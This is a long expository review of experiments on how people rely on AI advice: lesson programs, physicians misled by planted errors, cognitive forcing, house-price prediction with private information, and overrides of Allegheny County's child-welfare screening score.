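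Suppose that in 100 similar road images, people alone would judge about 75 correctly and the AI about 90. If people currently follow the AI on a random 20 of these images, they can expect 78 correct answers (18 + 60). Following the rule "use the AI here" would raise this to 90, a gain of 12. If they already follow the AI on 80 of the images, they can expect 87, and the same rule would add only 3. A correct lesson can therefore be hardly worth teaching when people already mostly follow it.

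The program searches for groups of cases with a large gain, in which most cases favour the same choice. A language model then describes each group in words. It first described one group of images as showing a highway at night in various kinds of weather. The program looked for images outside the group that also fitted this description, and found a city street full of cars at night. After two rounds of such corrections, the description specified that the highway was uncongested.

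In each lesson, people first judged an example and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then read the description and the recommendation, saw how accurate people and the AI were on the whole group, and could browse more of its images. At the end, they repeated the lessons whose examples they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tried the course on two tasks. In one, people looked at blurred photographs taken from cars and decided whether each one showed a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with the help of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. The traffic-light study had 50 participants per condition, and each judged 20 images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

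| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with AI, after lessons, with recommendations on screen | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Person with AI, no lessons, with recommendations on screen | 81.4 | 69.8 |

Lessons raised accuracy on the traffic lights from 77.2 to 82.6 per cent, a statistically significant gain. A simpler course, which gave feedback on examples without describing the groups, reached 80.4 per cent, which was not significantly better than no lessons. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the descriptions may explain the full course's advantage. But the two courses' results differ by only 2.2 points, and each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the experiment can't establish that the descriptions mattered.

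The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues give two likely reasons. GPT-3.5 was about 20 points more accurate than the participants, so they had fewer useful chances to overrule it. Its explanations also often contained signs of uncertainty, such as a note that a question didn't specify which president it meant, so readers had little need for a lesson about unreliable topics. Participants without lessons already did slightly better than the AI alone, which suggests that their habits needed little correction.

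On the traffic lights, by contrast, people and the AI were about equally accurate. Always following the AI would have given nearly the same score as always ignoring it, so any gain had to come from knowing whether the person or the AI was better on a given image.

After the lessons alone, people pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 25.5 per cent of the traffic-light images. When the screen also displayed a recommendation, they did so on 66.5 per cent but were no more accurate. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the recommendations changed people's level of reliance without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

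These lessons are out of date, because GPT-3.5 is obsolete and a newer model will fail on different questions. The method could produce lessons for a new model, but someone would first have to collect people's decisions, the AI's outputs and the correct answers again. Allegheny County has replaced its screening model twice since 2016. It would have needed a new course each time, and its only large set of "correct answers" would have been proxy labels.

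### Physicians with a general course in AI

A general course in AI literacy remains useful when models change. It teaches what AI systems can do, how to use them and why their output needs checking. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians registered in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate answers critically.

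In the trial, which ran from June to August 2025, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources, but they didn't have to use the AI. Half of the physicians received the AI's recommendations unchanged, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

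Physicians who saw unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those who saw the planted errors scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physician's top diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. The average scores include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap on the three altered cases was about 23 points.

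The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians who have taken the course. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Without the training, the physicians' performance might have dropped twice as much, or by the same amount. To measure the course's effect, researchers would have to randomise who takes it and give both groups the same planted errors.

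Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial's result may show the effect of wrong information from any source. A confident but mistaken note from a colleague may also mislead a physician, and that would not be called automation bias. A further control group could test this by receiving the same three wrong recommendations, in the same words, but attributed to a human colleague. If this group's scores fell just as far, the errors would have little to do with automation, whereas a smaller drop would mean that part of the effect was specific to AI.

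The outcome would affect what a course should teach. If physicians defer to AI in particular, they need to learn about its weaknesses. If they are easily misled by any plausible suggestion, practice at looking for evidence against a diagnosis may help more than learning about language models.

The comparison between good and bad advice also cannot isolate over-reliance, because correct advice can raise scores. Suppose that physicians would score 75 per cent on the three altered cases without any advice, 85 per cent with correct advice and 62 per cent with wrong advice. Of the 23-point gap between correct and wrong advice, 10 points would come from losing the help of a correct recommendation and 13 from being misled. Only the 13 points would be evidence of over-reliance, since even a physician who ignored every wrong recommendation would score 10 points below a colleague with correct ones.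 A group working on the same cases without AI would separate the two effects.

### Making people think before they accept

Training relies on people remembering a lesson when they need it. An organisation can instead require reviewers to complete a step before they accept an output. Researchers call such requirements cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts people before they act on a first impression.

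Another way to change the procedure is to have the machine do less, so that people have to stay involved. In a study of pilots by Sarter and Schroeder that Manzey and colleagues describe, wrong advice about ice on the aircraft did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only reported where the ice was. Manzey and colleagues tested the idea on 56 engineering students in the spacecraft simulator. One version of the aid only named the fault, another also recommended what to do, and a third carried out the repair once the student had agreed. Complacency and automation bias appeared with all three, so it is uncertain whether giving the machine a smaller role helps.

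Cognitive forcing leaves the AI's role unchanged. In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, it reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but people found the most effective versions frustrating. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) looked for a less burdensome version for a newer kind of output, the plan an AI system proposes before it carries out a longer task. A plan for summarising product reviews, for instance, lists the steps the system will take. Reading the plan should reveal whether the system has misinterpreted the request, but a neat list of steps can also lead people to trust the plan more than they should.

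Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 participants writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before seeing the draft, some had to answer short questions about the plan's assumptions. Others had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both exercises, and a control group did neither.

The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the work feel more demanding. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. But people thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so an organisation that chose a procedure by asking its reviewers which one they found useful might pick the less effective one.

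A simpler form of cognitive forcing requires people to record their own answer before they see the AI's. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this would help doctors notice that an AI system was breaking down. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors.

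Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, looked at two visual displays of each and classified it as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before the recording. The others first gave their own classification, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds. Everyone had read that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation.

The experimenters supplied the recommendations, which they had edited so that the AI appeared to get worse. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the final block, the sound and the pictures also came from different recordings, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong. Participants were not told the correct diagnosis at any point in the procedure.

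Participants classified 81 per cent of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58 per cent in the last. They must have rejected many wrong recommendations, since anyone who followed the AI throughout the last block would have scored zero. But they did worse than people working alone, and from the second block onwards they would have done better on average without the AI. Some participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation. Their unassisted answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so harder recordings or tiredness are unlikely to explain the decline.

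Answering first did not help overall. In the last block, participants who answered first judged 52 per cent of the recordings correctly, while those who saw the AI's recommendation first judged 65 per cent correctly. Answering first had led them to a better answer, but they abandoned it often enough to lower their scores. Answering first also had mixed results in Fogliato's experiment on re-arrest. Its benefit evidently depends on whether people know when to keep their first answer.

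Few participants noticed that the AI was failing. Six of the 48 mentioned falling reliability without prompting, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

Participants who answered first also became less confident in their unassisted judgements, although these were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. This is plausible, because someone who hears a murmur and reads "normal" knows only that she or the AI is wrong, and if she believes that the AI is right 96 times in 100, she will usually assume the mistake is hers.

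Counting disagreements might have helped her more. Suppose that a doctor is right 75 per cent of the time on her own and that her errors are unrelated to the AI's. If there are two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. They therefore agree in 70 per cent of cases when the AI is 90 per cent accurate (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), 50 per cent when it is right half the time, and 25 per cent when it is always wrong. The doctor could notice that agreement had fallen without knowing any of the correct diagnoses, but she could not tell from the fall alone whether she, the AI or the mix of patients had changed. Over ten recordings, a small drop could easily be chance.

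The study is a limited guide to hospital practice. The doctors had no patient to examine and no other test results. Reliability always declined in the same order and finally reached zero, which is more extreme than most real malfunctions. A real system might deteriorate more gradually, which would be harder to notice. The last block combined wrong recommendations with mismatched sound and pictures, so it is unclear which of the two caused its results.

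Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should either do better than the AI alone or at least do no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants scored 81 per cent, below the AI's 90, so they failed the first standard. In later blocks they beat the AI but did worse than unassisted people. An organisation should therefore decide in advance whether it wants reviewers to improve a good system or to limit the damage from a bad one, and it needs correct answers to check whether they have done either.

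### Errors that were there to be found

Reviewers usually had access to evidence against the wrong outputs. In the spacecraft simulator, they could verify most diagnoses with two to four readings. Mozannar and colleagues removed a supporting sentence from each Wikipedia passage to make the questions harder, but left the answer in the text. The doctors could replay each heart sound as often as they liked. Some errors were harder to find, since a blurred traffic light or a faint murmur is more ambiguous than a tank level, but looking or listening more carefully could in principle improve the decision.

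The experimenters also knew where the errors were. Bahner and colleagues could tell trainees which faults they had overlooked, and Mozannar's program could choose lessons by calculating which mistakes each would prevent. The experimenters therefore used known answers to train people as well as to test the training.

In the experiments with the simulator, road images and heart sounds, people had no private information that could justify rejecting a correct output. If a doctor called a normal heart sound abnormal after the AI had classified it correctly, the researchers could count her decision as an error without asking what else she knew about the patient.

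## Experiments in which the reviewer knows something the model does not

A doctor who had examined the patient might have had a good reason to reject a correct reading of a heart sound. Some researchers have created similar situations in experiments by giving participants information that the model lacks. They can then observe whether people use it and, in tasks with known answers, measure whether it helps.

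### Practising on child maltreatment reports

In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) wanted to train people for decisions in which no recorded outcome matches both what the model predicts and what the reviewer is trying to achieve. They propose replacing the usual definition of appropriate reliance with critical use, which centres on a person's ability to interpret an AI's predictions in light of knowledge that the person has and the model lacks.

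Critical use is a standard for how someone decides. For example, a screener might hear from a neighbor that the children next door have been asking for food. If she considers whether the score could already reflect this, and then whether the new information changes the risk enough to matter, she is using the score critically, whether or not she follows it.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also objects to grading people by how a case turned out, because such grades don't account for how little people could know when they decided. It proposes comparing them with an ideal decision-maker instead, as Guo and colleagues' measure does, but that comparison requires ground truth. Critical use can be assessed without ground truth, but it is harder to score.

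Kawakami and colleagues ran a randomised online experiment on child maltreatment screening. Novices practised making decisions with an AI's predictions, at an accelerated pace and with no real family at stake. Afterwards, they disagreed with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. Their explanations of their decisions showed that they had used the case narratives, which the model did not have, to learn when to rely on its predictions.

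The result is encouraging because the novices found the right kind of information and used it to decide whether to follow or overrule the model. An observer can establish this without knowing what later happened to any child. The result does not show whether the novices gave the information the right weight.

A year earlier, in their paper on learner-centred training, Kawakami and colleagues had outlined two exercises for people who use the AFST. In one, a worker would see the model's prediction for a real past case, make a decision, and get immediate feedback. Someone would have to choose what counted as a correct decision, and feedback based on removals could teach the worker to ignore the remark about food.

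In the other exercise, the worker would guess the model's score and then see the actual score. Her guess can be checked because the score is known even when the child's future is not. She might read a file with one unproven report from six years ago, guess 7 and find that the model gave 15. After many such guesses, she would have a rough idea of what the score already reflects and therefore of what a phone call can add. She would not learn whether 15 was the right score for the family. The group intended to refine both sketches with social workers and had not yet tested either.

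### What resemblance to experts can show

Experts' decisions are a tempting substitute for a missing answer key, but how much a resemblance to experts proves depends on what is similar.

Suppose a novice and an expert review the same 100 cases, and each overrides the model in 30. The novice has learned nothing and picks her 30 at random. On average, she will pick 30 per cent of the expert's 30 overrides, which is nine.

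| | Expert overrides | Expert follows the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novice overrides** | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| **Novice follows the model** | 21 | 49 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two people have identical override rates and make the same decision in 58 cases, yet the novice has no idea which cases the expert would override. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that would have been possible:

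κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.58, so kappa is zero. If the novice had shared 24 overrides with the expert instead of nine, they would have agreed on 88 cases, and kappa would have been 0.30 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.71.

Comparing the rates in more detail helps less than one might expect. Suppose half of the 100 cases have low scores and half have high ones, and the novice and the expert each override 20 of the low scores and 10 of the high scores. Both are then more willing to send an investigator against the model's advice than to close a report against it. But if the novice still picks her overrides at random within each half, the two will share about 10 overrides and agree on about 60 cases, only two more than before.

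A convincing comparison would therefore match decisions case by case. It would also need more than one expert, because experts disagree. If the kappa between two experts is 0.4, a novice who reaches 0.4 with each of them agrees with them about as much as they agree with each other.

Even perfect agreement with experts could mean that the novice has copied their mistakes. Suppose that experienced workers tend to dismiss callers who are in a custody dispute with the parent, and that some of these callers are telling the truth. In 100 cases, an expert makes 30 overrides, of which 18 are sound and 12 are mistakes of this kind. A novice who copies all 30 agrees with the expert in all 100 cases. Another novice, who makes only the 18 sound overrides, agrees in 88, so anyone who used the expert as the answer key would rank her below the first novice even though she made fewer mistakes.

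Allegheny's screeners had few opportunities to correct such habits through experience with the AFST. Kawakami and colleagues report that workers had little or no chance to learn about the tool or how to work with it. The workers focused on the child's immediate safety, while the model predicted over a much longer period, and they were unsure how to combine the two. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed an incorrect estimate of risk, so experienced workers' disagreement has some value as a standard.

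The novices' explanations are useful here because they refer to particular facts. A participant who mentions a detail from the narrative has at least read it. She may still have decided first and looked for a reason afterwards, or chosen a detail that sounds alarming but has little bearing on risk. Researchers could test the first possibility by giving other participants the same case and score with that detail removed. If those participants overrode the model just as often, the detail probably had little to do with the decision.

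### Hiding facts about houses from a model

Researchers can test whether private knowledge improves decisions by taking a task with a known answer and withholding some of the information from the model. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) did this with house prices in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*. They were partly motivated by field research at the child maltreatment hotline, where call screeners varied considerably in whether they realised that the algorithm had no access to the call. Even an experienced screener can hardly use the score critically without knowing this.

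The researchers recruited 664 people online, some through Facebook groups for home buyers and property investors. Each participant predicted the sale prices of 24 houses. For each house, they saw eight facts and a prediction from a statistical model that used only five of those facts. The researchers withheld from the model the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the material and finish. This reduced its accuracy from 80.63 to 69.77 per cent.

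They also chose the houses so that the missing facts would have raised the model's prediction in half the cases and lowered it in the other half. Otherwise, people could have done well by always guessing a little higher than the model, without looking at the house.

Participants learned the actual price after each of the first 12 houses and received no feedback on the last 12. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group read nothing about the three facts the model lacked. Another read which facts these were once, before the practice began. The third read this at the start and again beside every house, where the three facts were highlighted in yellow.

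People used their extra information well enough to beat the model. On the last 12 houses, their predictions were on average $17,841 closer to the true price than the model's. The advantage was $17,466 without a notice, $15,560 with the single notice and $20,226 with the repeated one. However, neither kind of notice improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount compared with no notice.

The repeated notice did change how people arrived at their predictions. Holstein and colleagues fitted an equation to reconstruct each participant's answer from the model's prediction and the three withheld facts. Its error fell to almost half when people saw the notice beside every house. The whole change came from the participants, about a quarter of the sample, who had already spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale. Without constant reminders, they had apparently paid less attention to the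 model and made their own estimates from all eight facts.

One experienced participant, who had received the single notice, commented that the model's predictions were useless, partly because the model lacked some of the facts. Another, who saw the notice every time, described starting from the model's prediction, assuming it was for a house with average bathrooms and finish, and then adjusting the price for the actual values. The second method is a good example of critical use. The first participant also knew what the model lacked, but took this as a reason to discard predictions that could still have been useful.

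Less experienced participants also responded to the repeated notice. They gave more weight to the material and finish, the most informative of the withheld facts, with the weight rising from about 0.22 to 0.31 on a standardised scale. But those who saw only the single notice predicted prices slightly less accurately than those who saw none. Holstein and colleagues suspect that the single notice reduced participants' trust in the model without showing them how to use the model better, and that reminders about specific facts limited this scepticism. The estimated harm was only about twice its standard error and was one of several comparisons, so it could be due to chance. If the effect is real, a single introductory talk about the information a model lacks could make new reviewers worse.

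Feedback may explain why the notices made so little difference to accuracy. After seeing 12 real prices, even participants without a notice had learned to use the bathrooms and the finish. In the final comments, 62 per cent mentioned the bathrooms and 51 per cent the finish. Holstein and colleagues suggest that notices could help more at a hotline, where workers have hundreds of facts to consider and nobody promptly tells them whether they were right. Their experiment can't confirm this because all the participants practised with the correct answers.

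Only 4 per cent of participants said they had used the type of heating, but the rest lost little by ignoring it. Heating predicts prices well by itself, but adding it to the model raised accuracy by 0.80 per cent, compared with 6.23 per cent for the material and finish. Most of what heating indicates about a house's price was already present in the facts the model used. Anyone who raised the model's prediction because of the heating would have counted much of the same evidence twice.

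Some less experienced participants who had read a notice tried to take the heating into account during practice. The effect disappeared in the test, presumably because they had learned from the real prices that doing so didn't help. This was easy to learn because 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same type of heating. A screener may face a similar problem if a caller describes the mother's drug use and the county's records already contain her treatment history. But the screener won't get a series of correct answers from which to learn how much the caller has added.

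Holstein and colleagues also made the private information unusually easy to use by listing it in a table. They describe an earlier house-price experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (2022), in which participants could look at photographs of the houses, and count it among the studies showing that people can successfully combine context with an AI's recommendations. A photograph is more like a phone call than a table is, because the viewer has to decide which details matter.

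A caller's hesitation or tone of voice is even harder to record in a table. Holstein and colleagues warn that asking experts to write down their criteria can push them towards reasons that are easy to communicate but less reliable. This complicates using written explanations to train people for critical use, because a screener who must justify every override may learn to prefer the facts that look best in a justification.

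De-Arteaga and Holstein published further work on these notices in 2024, covering two online experiments. The notices could change how people combined the model's predictions with their own information but did not always improve performance, according to *Outcomes*, a list of publications from CASMI, an AI safety centre at Northwestern University.

### Giving the model the same weight every time

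A person can have useful private knowledge, know that the model lacks it and still apply it badly. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, hypothesise that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's and keep the weights constant, whether or not they have valuable private information about the case in front of them. They call this naïve advice-weighting. In symbols,

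final prediction = w × own prediction + (1 − w) × algorithm's prediction,

where w stays the same from case to case.

Suppose, for example, that an estate agent is valuing two houses. The model predicts $200,000 for each, and she thinks each is worth $240,000. She values the first house more than the model does because it has a new kitchen that is missing from the model's data, and she is right. She values the second more because of the year it was built, but the model already accounts for that, and its prediction is right.

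| Weight on her own prediction | Her final prediction for both houses | Error on the first house | Error on the second house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $208,000 | $32,000 | $8,000 |
| 50% | $220,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 80% | $232,000 | $8,000 | $32,000 |

The two errors add up to $40,000 whatever constant weight she chooses. A course that taught her to trust the model more would improve her valuation of the second house and worsen her valuation of the first by the same amount. She needs to rely on herself about the kitchen and on the model about the year. Guo and colleagues' discrimination loss measures the same kind of failure in choices between two answers.

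Reducing over-reliance may therefore do nothing to solve this problem. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports another house-price experiment, which compared assistance meant to encourage critical thinking with more traditional approaches such as explanations of the AI's predictions. The new assistance could be particularly effective at reducing over-reliance. But people can also reduce over-reliance by discounting the model equally on every house, as the agent does when she moves from the top row of the table to the bottom one.

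Changing the question may work better than changing how much people trust the model. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes that organisations ask people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that they have and it doesn't use, rather than ask them for a complete forecast of their own. The estate agent would answer "add $40,000" for the first house. She should answer "nothing" for the second if she knows that the model already uses the year of construction.

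The paper proves, for simplified models of forecasting, that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error. To see why this is plausible, suppose the agent is typically off by $10,000 when she values a kitchen and by $30,000 when she values everything else about a house. A complete forecast contains both errors, which combine to about $32,000 if they are unrelated (√(10,000² + 30,000²)). Her adjustment for the kitchen contains only the $10,000 error, because she leaves the rest to the algorithm.

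A hotline could ask screeners how far the call should move the score. In the earlier example of the family with a 10 per cent risk, the correct adjustment for the remark about food was to multiply the odds of harm by twelve. A screener would then have to judge only how much the remark adds to the records, instead of estimating the family's risk from scratch. The score-guessing exercise could help by showing her what the records have already contributed. Someone would still have to use outcomes to estimate whether the right multiplier is twelve or two, because she couldn't learn that from the exercise or the question.

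### When the reviewer and the model have seen the same evidence

Radiologists who work with AI have trouble with this kind of adjustment. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the conclusions of a working paper by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz. The paper compared radiologists with an ideal reasoner who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also failed to account for the correlation between their own information and the AI's predictions.

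The second mistake can make people too confident. Suppose that before a scan, a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having pneumonia. The radiologist sees a shadow that puts the odds at 4:1 in favour of pneumonia, and the AI also reports odds of 4:1. If the AI based its odds on independent evidence, the two findings together would justify odds of 16:1, or a probability of 94 per cent. But if the AI relied only on the same shadow, the odds are still 4:1, or a probability of 80 per cent.

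*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this situation with a mathematical model of a person who has private information, receives an AI's recommendation and may combine the two imperfectly. One of the two main factors in whether the AI helps her is how much its recommendation adds to what she already knows. In the example, the AI that responded to the same shadow adds nothing, so even a perfectly trained radiologist could not benefit from it.

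Some evidence suggests that this quantity matters in practice. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reanalysed data from four tasks in which people stated their confidence before and after seeing an AI's confidence. How much information the AI's confidence added to people's own judgements predicted how much they improved with its help. The study covers only four tasks, and the calculation requires knowing the correct answers, but the result suggests checking what an AI adds before blaming reviewers for using it poorly.

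The radiologists' two mistakes also make it hard to design a simple lesson. Teaching them to give the AI more weight would help when it had detected something they had missed. It could do harm when the AI's output was based on evidence they already had, because they would then count that evidence more heavily than before.

People may underweight an AI because they distrust it or because they are overconfident in their own judgement. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) separated these explanations in a study of fact-checking. Participants gave the AI too little weight, more because they overestimated the precision of their own information than because they had too little confidence in the AI. By contrast, the doctors in Schlicker's study of heart sounds came to doubt their own judgement too much. Training people to be less confident in their own judgement might therefore have helped the fact-checkers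 but made the doctors perform worse.

Both of the economists' studies raise the possibility that organisations should divide up the cases instead of teaching people to combine their judgement with the AI's. In radiology, unless someone can correct the radiologists' mistakes, the best arrangement is to give cases either to the AI or to a radiologist working alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. In fact-checking, the best policy is to automate the cases in which the AI is confident and send the uncertain ones to people along with its prediction, though showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases.

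The economists could compare these arrangements because they had a standard to score people and AI against on each kind of case. The hotline has no such standard, and the AI's confidence is a poor guide to which reports need a person. If the county automatically closed every report that the AI correctly rated at 10 per cent risk, no screener would hear what the neighbours had to say about food.

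## Evidence from child protection and courts: overrides on real cases

Some screeners in Allegheny County had been listening to such neighbours for years before the county introduced the AFST. In the practice experiment, novices learned to disagree with the model in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. Teaching novices to do this is worthwhile only if experienced workers overrule the model well. Researchers have examined how experienced workers decide about real families, and how judges who see risk scores decide about real defendants.

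### A fault that showed screeners the wrong score

For about its first year and a half, the AFST sometimes calculated scores from wrong data. The county's database could return a zero where a family's records held something else, so the model might treat a parent with a long child welfare history as having none. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors into live calls, but because the county later recalculated the scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare the scores screeners had seen with the ones they should have seen.

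The study covered 11,802 referrals in which a score had appeared and the screener was free to decide. The displayed score was usually correct or close to it, so the study mainly shows how people handled small errors.

| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory screen-in", all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory screen-in", but the correct score did not call for it | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, but the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
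| Score of 11 to 15, all other cases | about 30% |

Staff overrode 43 per cent of the wrong "mandatory" labels, compared with 34 per cent of all "mandatory" labels, although every override needed a supervisor's approval. They still investigated most of the wrongly labelled families, but some of those calls may have justified a visit regardless of the score.

They dealt better with scores that were too low than with scores that were too high. In the middle band, they investigated about twice as often when the score understated the risk. Families who should have had the "mandatory" label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever the screen showed, even when the score was more than 12 points too low. When scores were too high, De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only in the top band.

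Screeners could do this because they still had the call and the county's record system, where the information was correct. They had also learned to read those records before there was a score.

Screeners could have produced these figures without noticing any mistake, by deciding from the file and barely glancing at the score. But they can't have ignored the tool altogether. Among families whose correct score called for the "mandatory" label, the share investigated rose from 58 per cent before the tool to 71 per cent after it, while the overall rate stayed at around 45 per cent. Some of that rise may reflect the trouble of getting a supervisor's approval.

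De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have found the fault if the screen had also shown the facts behind the score. But a neat list of facts might have discouraged them from opening the file, causing them to miss more.

In this study, a score is "wrong" if it differs from what the model would have produced with the right inputs. A screener who corrected for a wrong score had recovered information the model was supposed to have (X in Guerdan's diagram). That is a useful safeguard, but it is weak evidence of how well she used Z, the information only she had.

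The investigators' decisions provide a check that did not depend on the model. Investigators never saw the score, and decided after their visit whether to open a case and provide services. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they did so for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15 per cent of the rest. The screeners had therefore referred many families that the investigators judged to need help. The figures cover only investigated families, so we can't tell from them how many similar families the screeners did not refer.

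De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool's introduction would do as well, since they would have less practice reading the records without it. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that in hotline screening, less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool existed. This could mean that newcomers use the score better or that they rely on it more. If they rely on it more, the human check that worked during the fault will weaken as senior staff leave.

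### Overrides and racial disparities

Another way to judge overrides is to ask what would have happened without them. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the Allegheny workers' decisions from 2016 to 2018 with a hypothetical policy in which the AFST alone decided and every score of 15 or more led to an investigation. They reported that the investigation rate under this policy would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, compared with 9 points higher when workers used the tool.

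The county then supplied a better dataset that, among other improvements, removed errors in identifying individual children. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations with this dataset. The table gives the corrected percentages of children investigated.

| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
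|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5 | 42.7 | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2 | 43.1 | 7.1 |
| Algorithm alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9 | 50.0 | 17.9 |
| Algorithm alone, "mandatory" cases only | 32.5 | 20.8 | 11.7 |

The workers' gap was much smaller than the algorithm's, but it had been almost as small before they had the tool. They kept roughly to their earlier pattern rather than adopting the algorithm's.

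The comparison depends partly on the cut-off. Following the algorithm with a cut-off of 15 would have meant investigating 58 per cent of all the children, well above the workers' rate. But investigating only the "mandatory" cases, about a quarter of the children, would still have produced a larger gap than the workers' decisions did.

A smaller gap doesn't prove that the workers decided better. If children in one group are more often in danger, an agency that investigates both groups at the same rate may leave some of the children in that group without help. Cheng and colleagues therefore also compared accuracy. They counted an investigation as correct if the child was removed from home within two years or reported again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened.

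By this measure, the algorithm alone originally scored 51.0 per cent and the workers 46.5 per cent. With the corrected data, the algorithm scored 48.4 per cent and the workers 50.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which was more accurate.

Better data could not have settled the question either. The calculation judges the decision the algorithm would have made by what happened after the workers' decision, which was often the opposite. It can also count a visit as a mistake when the visit prevented a removal. Stapleton and colleagues compare this to judging players by the rules of a game they are not playing.

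### Why workers say they disagree

The county's data show when workers departed from the score but not why. To find out, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) visited the hotline office in July 2021, where they watched staff at work, asked them to think aloud and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. Their paper, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, identifies four influences on how far workers relied on the AFST: what they knew about a case that was not in the model's data, what they believed about the tool's strengths and weaknesses, pressure from the organisation, and the difference between what the model predicts and what they were trying to decide.

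Cheng and colleagues describe several decisions from these visits. In one, a friend had reported a mother of four for using drugs and neglecting her children, and the score was 11. The screener recommended an investigation because the drug allegation came together with young children, a recent truancy report and serious dental problems. She said she would have closed the report if only one or two of these had been present.

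In another case, the score was 20. The screener had expected a high score because the family had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times and had several earlier reports. But she wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have served no purpose.

A third screener overrode a "low-risk protocol" label. The caller had said that a mother was withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine, and someone had made the same allegation before.

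These reasons are specific, and an observer could check most of them, such as whether the child was in custody. The second case also shows that a high prediction can be right and still give no reason to act, because the family's history may well make removal likely while a visit would change nothing.

Workers' beliefs about the model are less dependable. Six screeners and three supervisors said it scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and one screener gave families on welfare as an example. According to the county's own documentation, for 45 per cent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families had without them. By 2021 the model no longer used data on public assistance. The workers may still have been partly right, as one supervisor pointed out, because poorer families also appear more often in other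 records, such as those of public mental health services.

Workers had little information to test such beliefs. According to Kawakami's interviews, summarised in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), screeners thought the tool was unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly, and they had turned learning about it into a group game. The score-guessing exercise would make that game systematic.

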